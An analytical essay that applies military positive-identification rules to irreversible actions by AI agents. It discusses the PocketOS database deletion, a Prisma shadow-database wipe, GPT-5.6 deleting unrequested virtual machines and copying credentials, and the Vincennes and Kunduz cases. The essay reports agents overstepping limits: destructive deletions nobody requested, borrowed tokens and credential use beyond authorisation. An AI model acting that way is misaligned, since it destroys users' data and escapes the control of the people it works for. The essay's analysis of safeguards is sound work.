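# Positive identification standards as a template for irreversible actions by AI agents

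## Positive identification, AI agents and actions that cannot be undone

Positive identification (PID) is a military requirement that a soldier or pilot be reasonably certain, before attacking, that the proposed target is a legitimate military target. US troops in Iraq in 2003 carried this wording on a printed card. PID is part of the rules of engagement, the orders that set when, against whom and how a force may use violence. For instance, a rule might let a patrol shoot back at anyone who shoots at it, but require a commander's approval before the patrol calls an air strike on a house. When a rule allows fire, soldiers must still positively identify the target. If a man on a rooftop has something long and dark on his shoulder, they need reasonable certainty that it is a rocket launcher and not a television camera.

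AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a task by taking actions through software tools, have a version of the same problem. An agent with permission to delete files, close accounts or send payments can act on the wrong file, account or payee, and sometimes nobody on the spot can reverse the mistake. Several agents destroyed live data in 2026, and both the victim and the company that hosted the data documented one of those cases in detail.

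### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live one that its customers used to run their businesses. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The founder, Jer Crane, described the sequence of events the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

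The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy of the system where mistakes should do no harm. It ran into a credential mismatch, a problem with login details, and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. Nobody had asked for a deletion. The agent needed an API token, a string of characters that serves as a password between programs, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane's company had created that token for adding and removing web domains, without knowing that it also allowed the deletion of volumes. The agent then sent a single delete command to Railway, which hosted the database. Such a command is a tool call, meaning one request by an agent to a tool, whether to search, delete or pay. Railway's system didn't ask for confirmation, and the whole thing took nine seconds.

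Crane later asked the agent what it had taken the volume to be. It replied that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, and that it had not checked whether several environments shared the volume's identifier. This reply is limited evidence, because a language model explaining an earlier action produces new text to fit the question and the record in front of it, and by then the disaster was plain. Still, the explanation fits the independent facts. The agent was working on a login problem in staging, and wiping a live customer database would have been a strange way to fix it. Most likely, the agent meant to delete something disposable and deleted production data instead. Neither Crane's post nor Railway's account explains how the agent got the identifier of a production volume.

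Later retellings differ on basic facts. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) says the agent found a key to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, then searched for the backups to delete them too. The article relies on an interview with the head of a security company that sells protection against such incidents. Crane and Railway disagree about a good deal, but both describe a Railway token and one command. The discrepancy over the backups matters more than the one over the key, because searching for backups to delete would suggest that the agent intended to cause damage, whereas in Crane's account the same call deleted both the volume and the backups. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) gets the outline right but mistakenly names Anthropic, which supplied the model, as Cursor's operator.

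*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, gives Railway's account. Crane had written that every Railway token carries full powers. Abdelwahab replies that Railway did offer narrower tokens, some limited to a single project or environment, but that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious, and this token had the widest scope available. The two accounts differ more on the damage, mostly because they date from different days. Crane restored the service from a three-month-old backup and spent the Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the full database. It keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster, and the deletion had made the backups look unavailable to the customer.

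An agent's action is irreversible, in the sense that matters here, if the person or agent responsible cannot undo its effects with the means and authority they have. The deletion was irreversible by this definition. Neither the agent nor Crane could restore the data, and after more than 30 hours Railway still had not told Crane whether recovery was possible. A customer whose recovery depends on another company's private copies is relying on luck. Under this definition, whether an action is irreversible also depends on how it is carried out. The same deletion through Railway's web dashboard would have left 48 hours to undo it, while the command the agent used took effect at once. Railway has since given both routes the same delay.

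### A live database in the wrong field

In late July an AI agent erased the live database of a developer's personal website, according to Antipov (2026) in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (the title quotes the agent's admission that it had destroyed the database). The developer had connected the agent, Claude Opus 5, to the database at Supabase, a hosting service, and let it run commands and repair the database's structure. The agent ran a command in Prisma, a tool for managing changes to a database's structure, to compare two versions of that structure. For this comparison Prisma uses a scratch copy, the "shadow database", which it empties and rebuilds. The agent gave the live database's address as the shadow database's address, so Prisma emptied the live database.

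Prisma emptied the database. The reset affected all 22 tables and deleted almost 130 entries about software tools, 21 saved comparisons, and the site's users and reviews. Two tables disappeared entirely because Prisma rebuilt the structure from outdated files that did not include them. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676*, an entry in a public catalogue of harms involving AI, dates the event to 28 July and records that the developer had given the agent access to the live system. Most of the content could later be recovered or rebuilt.

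Antipov's headline attributes this to the model confusing the live environment with a test one. The record shows only that the live address ended up in a field meant for a disposable database. The agent may have mistaken one database for the other. It may equally have identified the database correctly but missed that the command would erase it, since the name "migrate diff" suggests a command that only compares. Only the first is an error about the target. A rule that agents must verify the target before every action they recognise as destructive might have caught the first mistake, but not the second, because the check would not have been triggered.

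Prisma's staff blamed the tool. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, explains that the shadow database is wiped at the start of every run with no prompt, so with one address in the wrong field, planning a change erases real data. Prisma's latest version has no shadow database, which removes this particular risk, but the underlying mistake is not limited to Prisma or Anthropic's models. Two weeks earlier, Bruno Lemos, a developer at the software company Unlayer, had posted about a similar loss involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6. According to Wright (2026), in *Developers Claim OpenAI’s New AI Model is Going Rogue and Deleting Files*, the model's explanation to Lemos was that it had mistakenly run destructive tests, which cleared his production tables.

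### Authority, identity and wisdom

A wrong-target error is a permitted kind of action carried out on the wrong person, account, record or system. Neither of the two database cases is a pure example. The clearest recorded example is in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document OpenAI published with the model. It includes an automated monitor's summaries of the model's use inside the company. A user had authorised GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, to delete three remote virtual machines (simulated computers that run on shared hardware), numbered 1, 2 and 3. The model did not find those names where it looked. Without asking, it substituted machines 5, 6 and 7, killed the processes running on them and force-removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 may have been lost, and stopped when the user objected.

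Any irreversible action by an AI agent raises three questions: whether the agent has authority to take that kind of action, whether the target is the right one, and whether the action is wise. People discussing these incidents often fail to separate the three.

In the virtual machine case, the user had already authorized deletion. The model had no authority over machines 5, 6 and 7, but this is true of the target in every wrong-target error, because a permission usually names its object. This is probably why authority and identity are so easy to confuse, but they call for different remedies. The user would have said yes if asked again whether deletion was acceptable. A person or program needed to check the names of the machines against the list.

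An agent can also act on the right target without authority. The same system card describes a job that could not read its files in cloud storage. GPT-5.6 Sol searched hidden stores of login credentials, copied some to another machine and restarted the job. The user had asked the model to keep the work running but had not authorised it to find and move credentials. Nothing in the summary suggests that it copied the wrong ones, so better identification would not have helped.

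A valid order and a correctly identified target do not make an action wise. Suppose an administrator tells an agent to delete last year's server logs, and the agent deletes exactly those logs a week before a court asks for them. Similarly, soldiers who have identified a gunman beyond doubt may still hold fire because he is standing in a crowded market.

Positive identification mainly answers the question about the target, but it also involves some law and policy about whom the force may attack at all, because the military standard requires certainty that the target is a *legitimate* one. On the battlefield, identity is mostly a matter of kind, such as whether a person is a fighter or a civilian, or whether an object is a launcher or a camera. Soldiers rarely need a name. An AI agent may need to establish what kind of thing it is acting on (is this volume staging or production?) or which particular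 thing it is (is this machine 2 or machine 6?), and a check that answers one question may not answer the other.

Matching a name is not enough to identify a target. In a handful of cases, GPT-5.6 erased users' files. OpenAI's explanation, as summarised in The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, is that the model tried to overwrite a variable that points to a temporary directory and wiped the user's whole home directory instead. Cybersecurity Dive reported that, in a security test run for Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real organisation because the fictional company it was told to attack had the same domain name.

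When the questions are separated, the PocketOS incident looks worse than a case of mistaken identity. The agent had no authority to delete anything, it had the wrong target, and deleting a volume to fix a login mismatch would have been a crude remedy even in staging. A proper check on the target would have stopped the deletion by showing that the volume belonged to production. But if the volume had belonged to staging, the check would have passed, and the agent would have gone ahead with an unrequested deletion using a borrowed token.

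The remedies that Crane demanded divide in the same way. Tokens limited to one operation or one environment deal with authority. A confirmation step, such as typing the name of the volume, deals with identity, but only if the name shows what the volume is for. The agent's command contained an identifier beginning "3d2c42fb", and no reader could have told from it whether the volume belonged to staging or production. Crane was also right to insist that the agent must be unable to complete the confirmation itself, because an agent can copy a name as easily as an identifier. Separate backups and Railway's 48-hour delay don't help answer any of the three questions, but they reduce the harm from a wrong answer.

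PocketOS already had something like a written identification rule. In its reply to Crane, the agent first quotes an instruction never to guess, written in capitals with an obscenity. It also cites a ban on destructive commands in git, the program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asks for them. That second rule concerns authority, and read literally it does not cover storage volumes. The first comes close to what positive identification requires of a soldier, but the agent did not follow it. Crane concludes that written instructions to a model are only advice and that the systems the agent calls have to enforce the rules. This one failure shows that an instruction alone can fail with nothing behind it to catch the error, but it cannot show how often such instructions work, because the cases where they do go unreported.

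### The parts of a working rule

No established proposal appears to apply positive identification, under that name, to digital agents, so the comparison is an analogy that needs testing at each point. Some differences suggest that agents should meet a stricter standard than soldiers do. A soldier under fire may have only seconds to decide, and hesitation can be fatal, while no one has mentioned a deadline for the PocketOS agent. A soldier also has no register of fighters to consult, whereas an agent can often easily check what a volume is attached to. On the other hand, a soldier can at least see the potential target, while an agent has only names, addresses and descriptions that somebody else wrote and that may be out of date.

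The PocketOS deletion suggests what a rule would have to contain. It would need a confidence threshold, a probability of being right below which the agent must not act without a further check. It would also need a way to sort actions by whether anyone can undo them, so that the threshold applies to deleting a volume but not to reading a log file. Before the deletion, the agent would have to do a lookup, a read-only tool call that returns the records from which it picks its target. In this case, that means asking Railway which environment the volume served. If the answer was missing or unclear, the rule would have to specify the next step, such as abandoning the deletion or asking Crane to decide.

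All of this could still fail if the agent is overconfident, as one that guesses "staging" may well be. That is a reason to add a gate, a check outside the model that holds a tool call until set conditions are met, and to train the agent so that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Someone would then have to audit the results, counting both the wrong targets that got through and the times the agent stopped work over a volume that was disposable.

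## How rules of engagement set the standard of identification

Positive identification is an order that armed forces give to their own troops. It applies the law-of-war principle of distinction, which allows forces to attack enemy fighters and military objects but forbids them to target civilians or civilian objects. Distinction is fairly easy to apply when everybody wears a uniform, but the difficult part of the law is what attackers must do when they cannot tell who or what is in front of them.

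### Doubt in the law of war

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 50(1), if there is doubt whether someone is a civilian, "that person shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 52(3) is narrower and applies only to objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as a house, a school or a place of worship. If it is doubtful whether the enemy is using such an object for military action, the attacker must presume that it is not.

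Article 57 also requires people who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not one. The presumptions would be weak without this duty to verify, because they only help if the attacker notices a reason for doubt. A commander who never looks at the surveillance footage may feel quite sure. The PocketOS agent failed to check its first guess, and an instruction to hold off when in doubt does little to restrain an agent that doesn't check.

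The Protocol does not state how much doubt rules out an attack. Read literally, it prohibits an attack if there is any doubt. Michael Schmitt, a professor of international law, and Michael Schauss, a US Army lawyer, reject that reading in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019) because states have always attacked some targets despite some doubt. In their account, the diplomats who drafted the Protocol between 1974 and 1977 argued about the question and left it open. Australia wanted the presumption to last until the person's status was "otherwise established". Belgium and the United Kingdom wanted it to lapse once there were reasonable grounds to suppose that the person was about to commit a hostile act. The conference rejected both amendments.

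Lawyers have since agreed that an attacker needs more than speculation, but they agree on much less beyond that minimum. The British military manual gives a person the benefit of the doubt only where the doubt is "substantial", and adds that the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect his own troops. Experts who restated the law of air and missile warfare chose the level of doubt that would make a reasonable attacker hold back, which is close to circular. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* on cyber operations calls the level "unsettled" for people, and its experts could not agree whether any presumption protects objects at all. The International Committee of the Red Cross asks for as much certainty as an attacker can reasonably achieve, given the available intelligence, the urgency and the harm a mistake would do.

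The United States never joined the Protocol. The edition of the Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* that Schmitt and Schauss discuss denied that the doubt rules bind every state as custom, but it did forbid attacks on "merely hypothetical or speculative" grounds. A critic in Just Security, an online journal of law and national security, noted that the 2015 edition also left verification out of its examples of precautions. The Army's 1956 manual had told attackers to take all reasonable steps to identify their objectives as military. The 2023 revision of the *Law of War Manual* requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. This brings US doctrine closer to the Protocol but does not settle how strong that information must be.

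### The 2003 card

A soldier on patrol can't consult any of this, so commanders reduce it to a few lines. The US land forces command for the Iraq war issued its version on a laminated card dated 31 January 2003, about seven weeks before the invasion. The card went to all Army and Marine personnel in Iraq, and Human Rights Watch's *Rules of Engagement for U.S. Military Forces in Iraq* reproduces its full text.

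The card begins by declaring enemy military and paramilitary forces hostile, which means that troops may attack them for what they are, without waiting for them to do anything threatening. It then attaches conditions, and positive identification comes first. The passage has three parts:

- a requirement, that troops must have PID before they engage;
- a definition, "a reasonable certainty that the proposed target is a legitimate military target";
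- a default for when identification fails, "contact your next higher commander for decision".

Article 50(1) of the Protocol requires that a person be considered a civilian in case of doubt, whereas under the card, a soldier who is unsure about the man on the rooftop passes the decision up to a commander. Escalation helps with identification only if it reaches someone who knows more or can find out more, such as a commander who has aerial video or knows that a friendly patrol is in the next street. The card gives no guidance for a commander who is as unsure as the soldier, and approval from a higher rank does not turn a doubtful person into a lawful target.

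Even after identifying a target, troops had to spare anyone who had surrendered or was out of the fight through wounds or sickness. They were to keep fire out of populated areas unless the enemy was using them or self-defence required it. The card barred attacks on roads, bridges, dams and other infrastructure except in self-defence or on a commander's order. Troops who had to fire on infrastructure were to disable it and, if possible, avoid destroying it. So the card contains a rough preference for repairable damage as well as a rule about identity.

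### From air combat to ground troops

John Merriam, a US Army lawyer, traced the history of positive identification in a 2016 article on which Schmitt and Schauss rely. US forces were using the phrase by the late 1980s. In the Gulf War of 1990–91, attack procedures barred pilots from releasing a weapon unless they could positively identify the target. At the start of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, the military extended the standard from air attacks to ground combat.

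The same wording now applied to a different task. A pilot on a planned mission is usually looking for a particular target, such as a bridge or a fuel depot, that other people have already chosen and approved. If it isn't where it should be, the pilot can often fly home without dropping the bombs. An infantryman has to work out whether a stranger is a fighter, often from behaviour alone, and the stranger may shoot first. Many pilots therefore lose little by holding fire, but a soldier who does so may be killed.

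An agent with a delete command is in a situation much more like the pilot's. It normally has a named object to find, someone has approved the action beforehand or should have, and it can return without having done the job.

Identifying a place also raises a problem that identifying a uniformed person does not, because a place's use can change. *Extending Positive Identification from Persons to Places* (Blank 2013) discusses conflicts in which forces try to destroy an armed group's infrastructure as well as its fighters, and mentions the "rocket villages" that Israeli forces faced in southern Lebanon. Under Article 52(2) of the Protocol, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and attacking it offers a definite advantage in the circumstances of the moment. A house that held weapons last month may now hold a family, so correctly matching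 it to an old intelligence report does not show that it is a lawful target.

### How a planned target is approved

For a planned strike, identification begins long before anyone reaches the area. The Joint Staff supports the most senior US officers, and its instructions on estimating collateral damage define identification more fully than the card does. Staff must have "functionally and geospatially defined" the target and be reasonably certain that the law of war and the rules of engagement allow an attack on it. Michael Adams and Ryan Goodman quote this definition in Just Security's *“Reasonable Certainty” vs “Near Certainty” in Military Targeting* (2018).

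"Geospatially" means that the analysts know exactly where the object is, and "functionally" means that they know what it does for the enemy. Coordinates with no account of what happens there are only half an identification, as is a report that the enemy has a command post somewhere in the district. In the PocketOS case, the agent had the equivalent of coordinates, an identifier that picked out exactly one volume, but it never established what the volume was used for.

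The Joint Staff's *Target Development Standards*, a 230-page instruction from 2016, describes how staff identify and approve targets. It warns in bold type that, in extreme cases, a failure of due diligence can have "negative strategic repercussions" for the United States and its allies (Aftergood, 2016, *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*).

In outline, under US doctrine, analysts build a file on a possible target, recording what it is, where it is, what part it plays in the enemy's operations and what an attack on it would achieve. Intelligence staff then vet the target by checking whether the intelligence in the file is accurate. Separately, the commander's staff, with legal advice, validate the target by asking whether an attack would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law and the rules of engagement. The commander's staff also keep a no-strike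 list of protected places such as hospitals, and planners check each proposal against it.

Vetting corresponds quite closely to identity, and validation to authority and wisdom. A target can pass either check and fail the other. Analysts might prove that a building is an enemy barracks when the commander has no reason to bomb it, or the commander might want to bomb a supposed barracks that is actually a school.

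A target that passes both checks must still be identified at the time of the attack. For targets that appear at short notice, doctrine sets out a cycle of finding, fixing, tracking, targeting, engaging and assessing, and the force establishes positive identification during the fixing stage. For planned targets, Article 57's duty to cancel means that new information can override an approval, since the approval is evidence only of what was at the site when it was given.

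### Self-defence

The card's second rule authorises force, including deadly force, to protect oneself, one's unit and friendly forces. It also covers prisoners of war, civilians facing crimes such as murder or rape, and certain other people and property under US protection. This rule does not mention positive identification.

US troops acting in self-defence respond to a hostile act, meaning an attack or other use of force, or to hostile intent, meaning the threat of imminent force. This standard depends much more on what a person is doing than on who they are. A soldier under fire from a window need not know whether the shooter is a regular, a militiaman or a terrified householder, but still has to identify the right window to return fire. NATO's card for its troops in Kosovo in 1999 also relied on conduct, allowing them to open fire only if somebody used deadly force to threaten them, friendly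 forces, or people or property under their protection.

A person's conduct can be as hard to interpret as their status. To show how difficult it is to tell whether a civilian is taking part in hostilities, Schmitt and Schauss give the example of someone digging a hole beside a road, who might be about to plant a bomb. A patrol judging hostile intent would face much the same problem.

The military dispenses with proof of status mainly for self-defence. An AI agent that clears old records or pays invoices has almost no equivalent reason, because nothing will attack it while it checks that it has the right record or invoice. An agent that blocks intruders on a network partly differs, since waiting may let the intruder do damage. For most other agents, a rule borrowed from the battlefield should leave out the self-defence exception.

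### Reasonable certainty and near certainty

In 2013 the Obama administration published a policy that set a stricter standard than the card's for counterterrorism strikes outside the United States and away from active battlefields. It required "near certainty" that the terrorist target was present and that no non-combatants would be injured or killed. The first Trump administration replaced the policy, reportedly in 2017. According to reports described by Adams and Goodman, the new version lowered the standard for the target's presence to reasonable certainty but still required near certainty that no civilians would be harmed.

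Adams and Goodman point out that these conditions leave out an earlier decision, whether the man is a terrorist whom officials may lawfully attack. The 2013 guidance left it to subordinate rules of engagement to set how sure officials had to be of that. Officials could be nearly certain that their target was in the house, be right, and still kill a civilian because they had wrongly judged him to be a lawful target. On one reading, the condition about civilian harm closes this gap, since officials can't be nearly certain that no civilian will die unless they are nearly certain that the target isn't one. On another reading, that condition covers only bystanders.

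The same separation explains why a lower standard for presence is not necessarily a legal problem. If everyone in a camp is an enemy fighter, attacking it does not violate the principle of distinction even if the wanted commander turns out to be away, so requiring his presence is a policy choice. Similarly, an agent can be quite sure that it has found the volume it was looking for but be wrong that the volume is disposable. Raising the threshold for the match would not correct that error.

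Neither phrase has an official numerical threshold. Adams and Goodman say that "near certainty" has no long-established usage. Israel said that it had applied "reasonable certainty" to both objects and people in Gaza in 2014, and Adams and Goodman think that phrase is broad enough to cover anything from clear and convincing evidence to something approaching proof beyond reasonable doubt. The two standards may therefore overlap. When officials have weeks to prepare a strike and their own side is in no danger, "reasonable certainty" could require about as much as "near certainty".

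These counterterrorism standards are presidential policy, and presidents change them. The 2017 version reportedly let the president suspend or modify its restrictions for a given operation or area. Adams and Goodman note the possible objection that spokespeople could then say a strike had followed the policy without revealing which exceptions applied. An article in Lawfare later argued for near certainty about both identity and civilian protection in strikes on Afghanistan from outside the country. The Biden administration tightened the general policy in 2022, and the second Trump administration loosened it in 2025.

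Later in 2025 US forces began lethal strikes on people whom the government accused of trafficking drugs. According to the Reiss Center on Law and Security at New York University, an analysis of the campaign by Goodman and Rebecca Ingber covers both the reasonable certainty standard used for the strikes and the administration's reinterpretation of the term "designated terrorist organization". The two are connected because a certainty standard requires certainty that someone fits a description. If officials widen the description, forces can meet the same standard and kill people whom the older description would have excluded. An organisation would have the same problem if it set a strict certainty threshold for its AI agents but let them treat any unlabelled storage volume as disposable.

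### Whether a fixed standard makes sense

Schmitt and Schauss think the term "positive identification" (PID) has caused confusion, an opinion they base partly on teaching the rules to US and allied forces. They think "positive" wrongly suggests a fixed threshold of certainty, when the level the law requires depends heavily on the circumstances. They also object that rules of engagement often use PID to impose checks beyond what the law requires, which leads people to mistake a policy for a legal duty.

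Merriam argues, in a passage that Adams and Goodman quote, that attaching "reasonable" to "certainty" makes a flexible standard sound like an amount of evidence. At a high headquarters with plenty of time and surveillance, "reasonableness may very well approach certainty". A small-unit leader with seconds to decide and few sources of information can reasonably act on much less. Adams and Goodman agree that the standard varies with circumstances. They argue that where commanders have the time and means to be nearly certain, the law itself may require near certainty, whichever phrase the president's policy uses.

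These criticisms are persuasive about the law but weaker as objections to the card, because commanders may set stricter rules than the law does and a soldier needs an order short enough to remember. The card also fixes less than its critics suggest. It sets the wording and a default, but "reasonable" lets the required certainty vary with the situation. An agent cleaning up storage belongs with the headquarters on Merriam's scale, because it usually has the time and the means to check.

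In 2012 Geoffrey Corn, an American law professor and former Army officer, proposed a more structured approach based on the Fourth Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that limits searches and arrests. American courts require more evidence for greater intrusions. A police officer may briefly stop and frisk someone on reasonable suspicion but needs probable cause for an arrest. According to Schmitt and Schauss's summary, Corn would make the evidence required for an attack depend on what kind of target it appears to be and where it is, and he would add two standards of proof from elsewhere in US law.

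| Proposed target | Standard taken from US law | Evidence the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy troops and military equipment | Reasonable suspicion | Some specific fact, interpreted with experience |
| Property normally in civilian use | Probable cause | A fair probability, not necessarily above one half |
| An apparent civilian in an area of active combat | Preponderance of the evidence | More likely than not that the person is taking part in the fighting |
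| A suspected enemy far from active combat | Clear and convincing evidence | Clearly more than "more likely than not" |

Under Corn's tiers, commanders would know in advance how much information they need, and later reviewers could judge the attack by the same standard. Corn was troubled by the trial of the Croatian general Ante Gotovina for the shelling of Knin, where the judges examined the bombardment at length without saying how much information the general should have had. An auditor reviewing an agent's deletions would have a similar problem if nobody had written down what the agent needed to know before deleting.

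Schmitt and Schauss prefer case-by-case judgement, which they consider more faithful to the law as states and the Red Cross describe it. The tiers are also hard to apply because a commander has to categorize the target before knowing which standard applies, and the category is often in doubt when fighters don't wear uniforms. "More likely than not" is a low standard for killing someone who looks like a civilian. If commanders regularly attacked at exactly that level of certainty, almost half the dead would be civilians. Corn expects the evidence to be much stronger when the person is visibly fighting, but his standard also covers people whom commanders judge on their habits over time.

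Corn's analogy to search law is weakest at its lowest tier, reasonable suspicion. American courts accept that standard for a frisk because a frisk is brief and limited compared with an arrest. Corn applies it to killing enemy troops, which is irreversible. He justifies this by the danger of hesitating against an organised army and by the strong initial presumption that people in enemy uniform are lawful targets. Neither reason applies to an agent with no enemy and no deadline. For agents, the more useful part of the analogy is the principle Corn had to set aside, that a brief and limited intrusion needs less evidence than a lasting one.

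In *Killing in the Fog of War* (2012), the legal scholar Adil Haque argues on moral grounds for a minimum standard that no military advantage can override. A soldier must not intentionally kill someone he believes to be a civilian, or someone he does not reasonably believe to be a combatant. Above that minimum, the certainty required rises with the relative cost of error. Haque rejects simply balancing the cost of killing a civilian against the cost of sparing a combatant. He gives extra weight to killing a civilian because he holds that killing an innocent person is morally worse than failing to stop someone else from killing.

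Schmitt and Schauss illustrate this with a soldier who sees three armed men. If the men currently threaten nobody, the soldier needs the highest grade of confidence that they are insurgents before acting. If they seem about to attack a comparable number of soldiers or civilians, a middle grade is enough. The soldier may act on the minimum, a reasonable belief, only if they seem about to attack a substantially larger number.

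In a later book, Haque explained that such a belief must meet two conditions. The evidence that the person is a lawful target must clearly outweigh the evidence that he is protected, and there must be enough reliable evidence to justify forming a belief at all. A single blurred photograph may fail the second condition even if everything in it suggests a lawful target. An agent that knows only that a volume's name contains "test" also fails it, because the agent has seen almost no evidence, even though none of it suggests production.

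Schmitt and Schauss also let the required certainty vary, but they weigh the military value of the attack against the harm of a mistake without Haque's moral weighting. They accept that an attack on an enemy's command system might be lawful despite "a significant likelihood of misidentification" if disrupting it is valuable enough. Haque would also allow more risk for a more dangerous target, but would always require at least reasonable belief, however valuable the target. This difference matters most for valuable targets, where people are most tempted to act on weak evidence.

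In *Deontological Distinction in War*, Kimberly Ferzan (2019) keeps Haque's idea of a minimum but moves it to the preponderance of the evidence. She argues that the minimum already reflects the moral difference between killing and letting die, so applying that difference again above the minimum counts it twice. Even if it does not, she gives the difference little weight there, because soldiers have special duties to protect one another. She also objects that relying on what the soldier believes raises conceptual and practical problems. One practical problem is that a gullible soldier and a cautious one may look at the same rooftop and form different beliefs, and an investigator can reconstruct what both could see much more reliably than what either believed. Similarly, an AI agent can report high confidence after checking nothing, but an investigator can see from its lookup log which records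 it consulted.

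## Why identification fails in war

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled airliner from Bandar Abbas, Iran, to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computers had recorded the radar data and most of the operators' console actions, a better record than most wartime mistakes leave. Investigators could therefore compare what the crew believed with what their screens showed, almost second by second.

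### Iran Air Flight 655

The Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian small boats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military and civilian aircraft shared. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. An operator labeled the airliner "unknown, assumed enemy". Rear Admiral William Fogarty reconstructed the next seven minutes in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

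Aircraft carry transponders, which answer a radio query with a code. Any aircraft can reply in Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. Flight 655 sent a Mode III code for the whole flight. Early on, though, the ship's identification supervisor saw a Mode II reply with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. According to Fogarty, the supervisor had selected the airliner on his console as it left the airport, but for almost 90 seconds the equipment kept querying the area around Bandar Abbas instead of following the plane. The Mode II reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground there, and atmospheric conditions that day could have carried its signal to the ship.

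Another operator, the tactical information coordinator, recalled querying the airliner again and getting only Mode III, but he still became convinced it was an F-14. The identification supervisor had looked at the civilian flight timetable, but Flight 655 was 27 minutes late. One officer jumped up and said the contact might be a commercial aircraft. Captain Will Rogers, who was following the gun battle, raised a hand to show that he had heard.

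The aircraft had climbed steadily since take-off and was above 12,000 feet, but in the last minute or so the coordinator reported that it was descending towards the ship. The officer advising Rogers on air threats had the correct altitude on a console in front of him, but he passed on the reports without looking. He later said of the operators, "I had no reason to doubt them". The large displays Rogers was using could not show altitude.

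Two Navy medical specialists suggested that the coordinator's mistake was "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced of a story unconsciously distorts new data to fit it. Fogarty also thought there could be a simpler explanation, that the coordinator read out the decreasing range and his listeners mistook it for altitude. The crew's memories aren't reliable enough to show which explanation is right. One controller insisted on an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the aircraft actually reached 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as it fell into the sea.

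Rogers consulted his superior, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who agreed that the Vincennes could fire if it warned the aircraft first. But Less had no live link to the ship's data, so he approved the crew's conclusion without being able to test it. The warnings were also a poor test. The crew addressed an "Iranian F-14" on the military distress frequency and an "unknown aircraft" on the civilian one. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening to either, because he was busy with the climb and two air traffic controllers. The crew nevertheless counted his silence as a sign of hostility.

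Two men aboard the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, identified the same aircraft as a regular civilian flight, and their captain judged that it was not a threat. Their task was easier because the Sides was not in the gun battle and the airliner was not heading towards it.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that any single error had changed the outcome. He argued that without the F-14 label, the contact would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Crowe thought Rogers could suspect the aircraft "until proved otherwise", and said that proof never came.

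Crowe's defence reverses the burden of proof in positive identification. Under the 2003 card, failing to identify a target is a reason to hold fire and call a commander, but on the Vincennes it left the aircraft under suspicion. The ship was acting in self-defence, where the rules depend on apparent hostile intent, and Fogarty concluded that Rogers had followed them. Fogarty listed the USS Stark among the influences on Rogers. An Iraqi aircraft had hit that American ship the previous year, and 37 sailors died after its crew did not fire. In *Rules of Engagement* (1993), Guy Phillips, a Canadian naval officer, treats the two ships as opposite failures and asks how commanders can find a middle course.

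After the engagement, Crowe initially repeated the crew's errors to the public, saying that the airliner had been outside its air corridor, diving, and flying at more than 500 miles an hour. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares these statements with Fogarty's findings, which contradict all three.

### The hospital in Kunduz

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130U gunship attacked a trauma hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders). The crew were supporting US special forces and Afghan troops, and meant to hit a Taliban-controlled building about 400 metres away. General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, told reporters in November that the crew had the right coordinates but had moved farther out to avoid a possible missile. From there the aircraft's sensors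 pointed at an open field, so the crew looked nearby for a building that matched the description they had been given, and chose the hospital.

The crew had a chance to correct this later, when the aircraft moved closer and its sensors lined up with the intended building. But they thought the hospital fitted the description better and went back to it. CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* confirms that the hospital "generally matched" the physical description of the target. Since the description fitted two buildings 400 metres apart, it was not enough to identify the target, and the crew had set aside the coordinates, which could have identified it.

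MSF had given the hospital's correct position to several US officials, and the military had entered it in its no-strike database. The aircrew had no ready access to that database during the flight, but their headquarters did. According to Campbell, the crew sent headquarters the building's coordinates about a minute before opening fire, and nobody noticed that they matched an entry in the database. The hospital also had no internationally recognised medical symbol that the crew could easily see at night.

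The crew began firing at about 2:08 a.m. MSF staff started calling US officials at about 2:19, but their messages passed through several levels of command, and the special forces commander did not stop the attack until about 2:38. The military investigation counted at least 30 dead. Doctors Without Borders (2016) puts the toll at 42, including 14 of its staff.

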